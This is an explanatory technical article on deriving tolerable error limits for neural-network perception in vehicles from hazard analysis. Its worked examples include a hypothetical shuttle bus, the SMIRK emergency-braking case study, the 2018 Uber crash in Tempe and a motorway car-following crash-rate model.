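# Setting worst-case error limits for learned perception systems from hazard analysis

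## What a tolerable perception error is and how hazard analysis produces one

A perception system turns raw data from cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surrounding objects, including their type, position and speed. Many cars, trains and aircraft under development use a neural network for this. Engineers train the network to generalise from labelled examples instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a pedestrian, and it always gets some inputs wrong. The vehicle can still be safe if the rest of it can compensate for these errors. To find out which errors are tolerable, engineers start with hazard analysis. This is a systematic search for dangerous situations and their causes, severity and frequency, and it identifies the accidents a perception error could cause. Engineers then decide how often those accidents may happen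 and use that limit to calculate which errors they can accept.

### Why an average score is not a safety requirement

Machine-learning researchers usually report performance as an average over a test set. A common measure for detectors is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. A figure such as "95% recall" leaves out most of what a safety engineer needs to know, even though it looks suitable for a contract.

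Suppose a car's camera captures each of 20 pedestrians in 20 consecutive images as the car approaches, and two detectors both have 95% recall on these images. The first misses each pedestrian in only one image, and the car brakes in time for everyone. The second detects the same 19 pedestrians in every image but never detects the twentieth, and the car hits that person. Average recall also doesn't account for distance, although a miss at 150 metres is usually harmless and the same miss at 15 metres may kill someone.

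Ordinary training makes this worse. Learning algorithms minimise the average error over the training data, and according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they do so by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. Rare cases are often the dangerous ones, so the National Academies recommend separate error rates for separate scenarios, with much lower rates where the harm is more severe.

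Describing the task in words does not solve the problem either. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, or how many wrong results in a row can occur before the vehicle does something unsafe.

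### Kinds of error and kinds of limit

A perception error is a difference between what the perception system reports and what is there, such as a missed object, a false object, or a wrong position, speed or class. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that "error" means something different in dependability engineering, where errors are causes of a system failure, than in machine learning theory. A wrong network output leads to a failure only if nothing downstream corrects it and the vehicle then acts dangerously.

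Which errors are dangerous depends on the function. For automatic emergency braking, missing a pedestrian means a collision, and detecting one who isn't there means braking hard for no reason, which Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* can itself cause severe harm. The detector therefore needs at least two limits, and they conflict because lowering the confidence at which it reports an object reduces misses but increases false alarms. Sometimes only one direction of error matters, as with a traffic-light classifier, which endangers people if it mistakes red for green but mostly annoys them if it makes the opposite mistake.

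An error limit is the largest perception error, or the highest rate of perception errors, that the safety argument allows. Limits come in three forms.

A limit on error size applies to quantities such as position and speed, for example "the reported position may be at most one metre off". In positioning, the alert limit is the largest position error at which an operation is still safe.

A frequency limit applies to events such as misses. Engineers state it per operating hour or per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the vehicle needs the function. For a pedestrian detector, the probability of failure on demand is the share of pedestrians it misses when the vehicle needs to detect them. Converting between the two units requires knowing how often demands arise, which depends on traffic and not on the network.

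A limit on duration counts consecutive wrong frames, because one bad frame is usually harmless. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera delivers ten frames per second travels 1.4 metres between frames. Losing a pedestrian for one frame reduces the distance left for braking by 1.4 metres, and losing them for a full second reduces it by 14. Whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame tends to hide them in the next, so nobody can calculate a duration from a per-frame miss rate without measuring that dependence. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would lose a pedestrian for ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

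Real requirements combine these forms, for example "the error may exceed one metre for longer than half a second at most once in a million hours".

### From hazard to evidence

Engineers in road, rail and air transport follow much the same chain from an accident to an error limit, whatever names they give its links. Take an automated shuttle bus, with round figures for the sake of the arithmetic:

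1. Hazard: the shuttle keeps driving while a pedestrian is in its path.
2. Accident scenario: a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the perception system misses them, the shuttle does not brake, and it hits them.
3. Safety target, the accepted level of harm for the whole system: at most one death in ten million operating hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. Share allotted to perception, also called the performance target: the engineers reserve a tenth of the total, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, for missed pedestrians. The rest has to cover brakes, steering, planning software and everything else.
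5. Error limit: a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path once in ten hours, and one in ten such collisions is fatal. The probability q of missing the pedestrian must then satisfy 0.1 × q × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so q may be at most 10⁻⁶, one miss in a million encounters.
6. Evidence: tests, proofs or operating records which show that q really lies below that limit.

Only the last step concerns the network. The limit in step 5 depends on a traffic count and an injury statistic. If pedestrians step out once an hour on a busier route, the same detector has to be ten times better. Step 4 is a design decision that no formula can settle. For a train or a signalling system, engineers often stop at the hazard and set a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest accepted frequency of a dangerous failure. They then don't need the injury statistics, but the rest of the chain stays the same.

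### HAZOP and fault trees

Two older methods do most of the work in the first steps. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through the design item by item and applies a fixed list of guide words ("no", "too late", "too much") to each flow of material or data, asking each time what could cause such a deviation and what would follow from it. For the output of a pedestrian detector in a car, part of the result might look like this:

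| Guide word | Perception error | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No value | A pedestrian in the lane is missing from the object list | The car does not brake |
| Wrong value | The pedestrian appears five metres farther away than they are | The car brakes too late |
| Too late | The report arrives half a second late | At 50 km/h the car has covered seven metres |
| Too much | The list contains a pedestrian who does not exist | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind runs into it |

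Probabilities are then calculated with a fault tree, a diagram that has the accident or hazard at the top (the top event) and component failures at the bottom (the basic events), joined by logic gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

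*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods in one workflow and applies it to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and similar installations. The team first lists the mission's requirements: recognise every installation on the list, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance and dock safely. They then use HAZOP to identify deviations. Applying the guide words "wrong value" to the data flow from the object detector to the path planner identifies misclassification as a cause, with erratic navigation, unsafe distance, collision and failed inspection as consequences. The mitigations include acoustic guidance, a larger distance whenever the detector's output is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. If mitigations introduce new safety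 properties, the team repeats the HAZOP.

HAZOP tables do not convert directly into fault trees, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write each hazard as a chain of events. In their example, a misclassified installation leads through three intermediate events to the loss of safe distance. Each chain becomes one path through the tree, with gates where paths meet. Engineers can then calculate up the tree, from known component failure rates to the hazard, or down, from a tolerable hazard to the failure rate that each component may have. The downward calculation rarely has a single solution, so engineers try allocations until they find one that the components can meet. If the network falls short, they retrain it.

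The underwater example does not produce a numerical error limit. The natural benchmark would be the performance of the human divers and remote operators who do such inspections now, but Dong and colleagues found that the lack of statistics on their performance could be an obstacle. They went on to measure the classifier's reliability but had no limit to compare it with.

Fault trees also make it easy to oversimplify in two ways. The first is to treat sensors as independent. In the shuttle example, a camera and a LiDAR that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would both miss only one in a million if they never missed for the same reason. But thick fog or a dark, low obstacle can defeat both, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. The second is to give a network a single failure probability, as one would for a relay. A network's errors cluster around triggering conditions such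 as rain, glare or long distance, and Burton points out that any measured failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur, which nobody knows exactly.

### Where the safety target comes from

Safety targets most often come from comparison with an existing system. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable ones in service, and the US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar rule to medical devices. For automated vehicles, the comparison is usually with a human driver, and researchers have studied targets ranging from equally safe to a hundred times safer. A target based on the average driver is easier to meet than one based on careful drivers, because the average includes people who drive drunk or tired.

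Codes of practice are another source, in which somebody else has already turned a safety judgement into a rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires, for example, that a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. An engineer can use this rule to calculate how far away the detector must report the pedestrian. With braking at 6 m/s², the value that the same regulation assumes when another road user cuts in, a vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so the detector must report the pedestrian before the vehicle is that close. However, the rule does not specify a tolerable miss rate.

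Where there is neither a comparable system nor a rule to use, engineers estimate the risk explicitly, as in the shuttle calculation, and compare the result with a general criterion. One such criterion is minimum endogenous mortality, which requires that a new technology not noticeably raise the risk of death for the age group with the lowest natural death rate. Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", engineers instead judge whether a further reduction in risk would be worth its cost and effort. They may therefore have to keep reducing risk below a limit, but the principle does not set that limit.

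### What the road-vehicle standards and EU law ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of car safety, but none prescribes a tolerable error rate for a perception network. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Together, these ratings give either a level from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must work, or "quality management", which means no special safety requirements. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) observe in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that, for software, the level involves no explicit estimate of failure probability. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as is usually the case when a network overlooks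 somebody. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from them, but they choose the values. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) complements both documents for components that contain AI. It calls for safety requirements on the AI system, matching requirements on its data, and monitoring after release.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) show that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to very different results for the same hazard. They analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that perception places the car on the motorway when it is really on a similar road alongside. Under ISO 26262 this hazard is classed as "quality management", partly because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 requires an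 assessment of the remaining risk, since people could suffer severe injuries and the driver may not be able to prevent them.

Abbaspour and colleagues then write illustrative requirements for the perception module. It must classify at least 99% of situations correctly, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and deliver a result at least five times per second. If every result counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, so the 99% requirement permits 1,800 errors and is redundant given the ten-hour limit of one. The example also sets a risk target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, but they do not calculate the sample limits from it. They propose testing, comparing the result with the target, and tightening the limits if the risk is too high. The example omits step 4 of the chain, the share allotted to perception.

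European law does suggest a figure. The European Commission's regulation counts false and missed detections among the hazards a manufacturer must control, and it defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Manufacturers set the acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value for market introduction, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The figure is not specific to perception, and the accident data cover all drivers, although under the main text manufacturers are also to consider how competent and careful drivers perform.

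The regulation is in force, in a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026. The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves the footnote unchanged and adds rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. The manufacturer must also state the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to, which is a limit on perception that the manufacturer chooses.

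### Two meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean a hard bound that holds for every input, or it can mean a very small probability. Burton writes the hard bound as

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating domain (the approved roads, weather, speeds and other conditions), the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G, for instance "no position is more than one metre off". A single counterexample, however rare, violates this requirement.

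The guarantee can come from the vehicle's controller. Rueß and Burton begin with a set S of safe states, such as all states in which the car still has room to stop. They ask which descriptions of the world would make the controller keep the car inside S, and they require perception to deliver one of these whenever the car starts in S. Engineers can apply this reasoning without looking inside the network. If they change the controller so that it tolerates less error, they have to derive the requirement again.

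According to the National Academies, formal proofs that a network meets such a requirement cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Dong and colleagues argue that a proof for every input is unnecessary, because every practical application accepts some risk. Users want to know what share of inputs is bad.

The probabilistic version therefore weights each input by how often it occurs. Among inputs that satisfy A, the weighted share that also satisfies G must reach a minimum, such as 0.999999. This requirement can tolerate a blind spot of any severity if it is rare enough. It also depends on the weights, which Burton concedes nobody can ever characterise perfectly for something as complex as road traffic.

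Engineers can combine proof with testing. They first prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as perception errors remain within a given set, which some researchers call a perception contract. They then test the perception system to estimate how often its errors fall outside that set.

### How many tests a small probability takes

A detector that misses pedestrians with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss. If n is large enough to make this chance 5% or less, a test with no misses lets engineers say with 95% confidence that the tested detector's true miss probability is below p. The smallest such n is about 3/p when p is small. Supporting a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters takes 2,995 encounters if there are no misses and about 4,700 if there is one.

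For the shuttle's limit of one in a million, the rule requires three million encounters. At one encounter every ten hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, or 3,400 years for a single vehicle. Directly confirming the indicative EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would also take 30 million hours of driving without a fatal accident. These long driving times are the practical reason for breaking a target down. If two independent sensors each have a limit of one in a thousand, each needs only about 3,000 encounters, but the shuttle's safety then depends on their independence, which takes far more than 3,000 encounters to confirm.

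The rule also depends on three assumptions. The encounters must be independent, so 3,000 frames from one drive, which is five minutes of video at ten frames per second, do not count as 3,000 trials. The encounters must also reflect the mix of conditions that the vehicle will meet in service. Finally, the network must stay the same, because retraining produces a new network and the count of encounters has to restart from zero.

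Several researchers have looked for ways to reduce the number of tests needed. Kaindl and Kramer propose using mathematical bounds on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. They would then use the result to calculate the hazard rate, which must not exceed the tolerable hazard rate. They report that the bounds available in 2020 were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

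Dong and colleagues enlarge the test set instead. They estimate how often the classifier fails in a small region around each known data point and weight each region by how often such inputs occur in operation. On a simple artificial data set with two input values, where the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong, the method gave a misclassification probability of 0.49%, with an upper confidence limit only slightly higher. That narrow interval depends on further assumptions. Every input within a region must have the same correct answer, and the estimates for different regions must be independent, which Dong and colleagues call hard to justify in practice.

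## Pedestrian detection for emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is one of the few functions for which researchers have published every step from the car's safety requirement to the neural network's test results. Three publications cover these steps, each building on the one before. Some of the limits they use follow from the hazard, but the engineers set most by judgement or took them from earlier work.

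### From the car to the detector

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, began with one requirement on the whole car: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." "Ego" is the usual name for the car under study. They assumed that it drives in the UK in daylight and changing weather, and that pedestrians cross only at crossings. A camera sends 30 images per second to an object detector, for which they wrote three requirements:

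- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames.
- It must report each pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres.

The 50-metre distance is the only figure derived from the hazard. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate, however, the car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it did not brake. If this is a mistake, it is on the safe side, because the extra 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react.

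The one-in-five rule comes from the car's design. Its computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. Gauerhof and colleagues give no calculation for the 50 centimetres, only their assessment that it leaves enough margin.

Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a network on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The network's log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. For those between 50 and 75 pixels, who tend to be farther away, it was 47%. These figures don't show whether a network could meet the requirements, because most pedestrians in the videos are much closer than 50 metres and the team lacked the software to test the one-in-five rule.

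In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) call this example compelling but object that it offers no general way to connect a requirement on the car with one on the detector. Their method starts from an accepted crash rate, which Gauerhof and colleagues never state.

### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a general six-stage method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The stages run from defining the scope to putting the network into the vehicle, and the first two produce the error limits.

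Engineers first assign the network its part of the vehicle's safety requirements. They consider what else could prevent an accident, such as a second sensor or a human who can intervene, and whether that human might trust the machine too much. They then rewrite the requirements in terms they can measure on the network. Finally, they check the rewritten requirements, either through expert review or by simulating a vehicle whose perception meets them. Only the simulation directly tests whether the requirements prevent accidents.

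AMLAS contains no formula for the limits. Domain experts or regulators have to supply the accepted level of risk. As an example of a finished requirement, Hawkins and colleagues write that a network should detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate a feature to within five pixels, but they do not derive either number. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) have since presented the method in a journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

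### SMIRK: six limits and a test

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published its code with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The operating domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

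SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage", which includes a second network, then rejects images that look different from the training data. If the detection passes this check, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The team identified two hazards in a workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the severity is very high, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for no reason ("ghost braking"), the accident can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team then set six limits. The scores below come from images that an independent group used for verification, except for the processing speed, which comes from simulated drives.

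| Requirement | Limit | Origin of the number | Score: detector alone / with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | Judgement: the illustrative figure from AMLAS | 96.1% / 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | Judgement, inspired by earlier research | 0.18% / 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | Judgement, inspired by earlier research | 0.21% / 0.015% |
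| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% (3% in the test) | Judgement: Gauerhof and colleagues' one-in-five rule with a percentage added | 0.13% / 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Judgement: from Gauerhof and colleagues | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | Braking distance: going faster would hardly shorten it | Slowest image took 0.052 s |

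The four-second threshold has a firmer basis. Borg and colleagues copied it from an earlier system but also checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the table.

The 93% has no such link to the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it as an illustration, and Borg and colleagues adopted it after checking that SMIRK could reach it. That check shows the limit is feasible, but not that it is safe. A detector that never detects one pedestrian in 100, and detects all the others in every frame, would satisfy every limit on misses in the table. The illustrative shuttle bus was allowed to miss only one in a million. The two are not directly comparable, because SMIRK has a driver who should also be braking, but nobody calculated how many of SMIRK's misses the driver would make up for.

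Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but it meets the one on runs of missed frames only under the looser of two limits. Their written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to fail, while their test allowed 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% failed.

The cage is necessary because the detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives. The cage cuts false positives from 330 to 23, but it also raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The verification images show three simulated pedestrians, and nearly all the additional misses are of one of them, a male construction worker. Over all distances, the cage raises the misses from 54 to 2,600 for him, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, and from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. The cage's network had learned what normal images look like from three other figures, none of them a construction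 worker. Checking the six limits would not reveal this difference between pedestrians, because each limit covers all of them together. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK also keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong decision can make SMIRK ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) remark in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the safety argument is huge even for such a restricted operating domain, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete.

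### How many frames the car can afford to miss

A limit on consecutive missed frames can come straight from the hazard, because it needs only the stopping distance. A car travelling at v metres per second, which reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, stops within

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², needs 8.3 + 17.4 = 25.7 metres to stop. If the pedestrian comes into view at 50 metres, the car has 24.3 metres to spare. At ten frames per second, the car travels 1.67 metres between frames, so the detector can miss 14 frames in a row and the car still stops in time. After 15 missed frames the car hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h, and after 20 at about 43 km/h.

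The allowance shrinks quickly with speed, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the car also covers more ground per frame. On a wet road, assuming that the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it shrinks further:

| Speed | Tolerable missed frames, dry road | Tolerable missed frames, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 49 | 44 |
| 50 km/h | 22 | 13 |
| 60 km/h | 14 | 4 |
| 70 km/h | 8 | Cannot stop within 50 m |
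| 80 km/h | 3 | Cannot stop within 50 m |

Real conditions can be worse than those assumed above. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The wet column above corresponds to about 0.4. In the paper's example, with a coefficient of 0.25 and a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance from 48 km/h is 50.7 metres, compared with 25.8 metres on a dry road. The paper also cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California. Increasing the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds reduces the allowance at 60 km/h on a dry road from 14 frames to 10.

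The calculation also assumes that one detection is enough to start braking. If the software waits for three consecutive detections, the allowance falls by two frames. To use a single limit for the whole operating domain, an engineer has to calculate it for the worst permitted combination of speed, grip and visibility, or make the car drive more slowly in the rain.

The full stopping distance is the safer basis for a limit because pedestrians sometimes stop in the middle of the road. If a pedestrian keeps walking, the car may only need to slow down enough for them to leave the lane before it arrives.

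### Missed frames come in clusters

An engineer cannot check the 14-frame allowance by multiplying a detector's per-frame miss rates together, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and misses cluster. *PerceMon* (2021), which describes a tool for monitoring perception while the car drives, notes that detectors frequently miss objects in consecutive frames. According to *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024), a state-of-the-art detector tended to produce several misses in exactly the sequences where the pedestrian was in danger.

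SMIRK's results show how strongly misses can cluster, even in a simulator with perfect weather. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of the images that contained one. If these misses were independent, two or more would fall within the same five frames about 0.002% of the time. Borg and colleagues measured 0.13%, roughly 70 times as much. Their five-frame count also doesn't show whether a run of misses lasted two frames, which is harmless, or 20, which at 60 km/h may be fatal.

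Clustering also affects the tracker, the software that links detections of the same object from frame to frame and retains the object when the detector briefly loses it. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives the example of a detector with a 5% miss rate that loses an object for three frames. A tracker that treats the misses as independent calculates only an 11% probability that the object is still there. The probability is 87.5% if the tracker accounts for the tendency of undetectable objects to stay undetectable. Trackers that assume independence therefore drop real objects too early.

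A tracker can still extend the run of missed detections that the system can tolerate. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and a physics-based calculation shows that five more misses lead to a crash. But a tracker can't help until the detector has picked up the pedestrian at least once.

A usable limit therefore has to apply to whole encounters, for example "at most one pedestrian in 100,000 may stay undetected for more than 14 frames after coming into view". Each approach to a pedestrian then counts as one trial, however many frames it contains, so there are far fewer trials than frames. SMIRK's verification set contains 208,884 images but only 1,848 scenarios. If the system had passed every scenario and the scenarios were independent, they would support a limit of about one failure in 600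 encounters with 95% confidence. Because every scenario features one of the same three figures, the evidence would support only a looser limit than this.

### Braking for nothing

Gauerhof and colleagues mention that the car should not stop unnecessarily, but they leave this requirement out of their example, so the example has no limit on false alarms.

An engineer can derive the limit on false alarms the same way as the limit on misses. Suppose the safety target allows one injury from unnecessary braking per million hours, and one in 100 unnecessary stops injures somebody, usually because the vehicle behind hits the car. The car may then brake unnecessarily at most once per 10,000 hours.

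SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false positives per image is hard to compare with such a figure. At ten images per second, the network would process 36,000 images an hour if it ran continuously, and the limit would permit 36 false positives. But the network runs only when the radar reports an object on a collision course, and how often that object is harmless depends on the road.

Many of these false positives would not cause ghost braking. Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the correct box around the pedestrian. The safety cage rejected every object that was not a pedestrian, so the remaining 23 false positives were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. Braking for them would have been right if they were on a collision course. However, the objects that SMIRK had to ignore were cubes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders on an otherwise empty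 road, a variety that Borg and colleagues acknowledge is very limited. SMIRK never braked for these shapes in the simulated drives, but this is weak evidence of how it would respond to a plastic bag or a roadside statue.

Waiting for another frame to confirm a detection reduces false alarms but uses up part of the allowance for misses. Uber's engineers made this tradeoff in the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

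### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when the radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. From then on the system tracked her until the crash, but what it took her for kept changing:

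| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
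| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because the company feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although these figures do not show how many followed unnecessary braking. After the delay,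 the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s². Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and still had enough time to stop. It needed about 52 metres, counting half a second of reaction time, the 7 m/s² limit and Uber's limit on how fast the braking force could build up. A correct prediction of her path as late as about 2.8 seconds before the impact would have been early enough, as long as the one-second delay did not apply.

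SMIRK's limits would have caught the fault only if the system had to report the object as a pedestrian, as SMIRK requires. By that standard, Uber's system missed her for the entire 5.6 seconds, or 56 consecutive frames at ten per second, and would have failed the limits on detection rate, miss rate and runs of missed frames. If reporting any kind of object were enough, the system performed well, and no limit on missed frames would have revealed a problem.

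But the limits can only detect errors in situations that the test data contain. SMIRK's simulated pedestrians walk in daylight without bicycles. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that nobody crosses away from a crossing, which is harmless in a worked example but similar to the gap in Uber's design. The 50-centimetre limit on position would not have helped either, because it applies to where a person is in a single frame, and the fatal error was in where Uber's system expected her to go.

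The missing requirement concerns consistency over time, and could be that the system must correctly predict the path of any object moving towards the car's lane within a certain time of first detecting it, whatever the object's class. In Tempe, that time was about 2.8 seconds. *PerceMon* shows how software can check a related condition during the drive: that an object detected with high confidence away from the edge of the image was also there in the previous frame. A similar check on the object's class would have failed repeatedly in the seconds before the crash.

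Two other safeguards were missing. The human operator was looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. SMIRK's hazard rating classes a missed pedestrian as easy to control, which assumes an attentive driver. Volvo's own emergency brake was off because it could have interfered with Uber's system. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors, its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Braking started only 1.4 seconds before the impact, but slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way.

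After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

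## Car-following on the motorway: from a crash-rate target to a rate of missed vehicles

Most of the limits for pedestrian detection came from judgement, because nobody had started from an accepted number of crashes. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) does so for a simpler task, following another vehicle on the motorway. It uses German crash statistics to calculate how often a perception system may miss the vehicle ahead. "MTBF" is the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. The derivation reduces to one multiplication, so it is easy to see which assumptions the result depends on.

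### From crash statistics to a limit on misses

In 2019, vehicles drove 252.8 billion kilometres on German motorways and had 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries. Oboril and colleagues assume an average speed of 100 km/h, which gives 2.5 billion hours of driving and one severe crash every 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, or more than 14 years of continuous driving. They suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better, with at most one severe crash in 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours.

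Missing a vehicle leads to a crash only if the car needed to react to it. If the vehicle ahead is pulling away, nothing happens. The model therefore multiplies two quantities:

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of being in a dangerous situation

A situation is dangerous if a perception error in it would cause a collision. To find out how common such situations are, Oboril and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach it in less than five seconds. The result depends on speed, so they split the driving time into three bands:

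| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 0.014 |
| All | 100% | | 0.199 |

Most of the dangerous time comes from closing on a slower vehicle that holds its speed. In the middle band, this accounts for 15.2 of the 17.6 percentage points, while braking vehicles account for 2.1.

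A car is thus in a dangerous situation about a fifth of the time. For at most one severe crash in 10⁶ hours, the car may miss the vehicle ahead at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 200,000 hours. If the target is one crash in 10⁷ hours, the limit is ten times stricter. Matching human drivers would allow one miss in about 25,000 hours.

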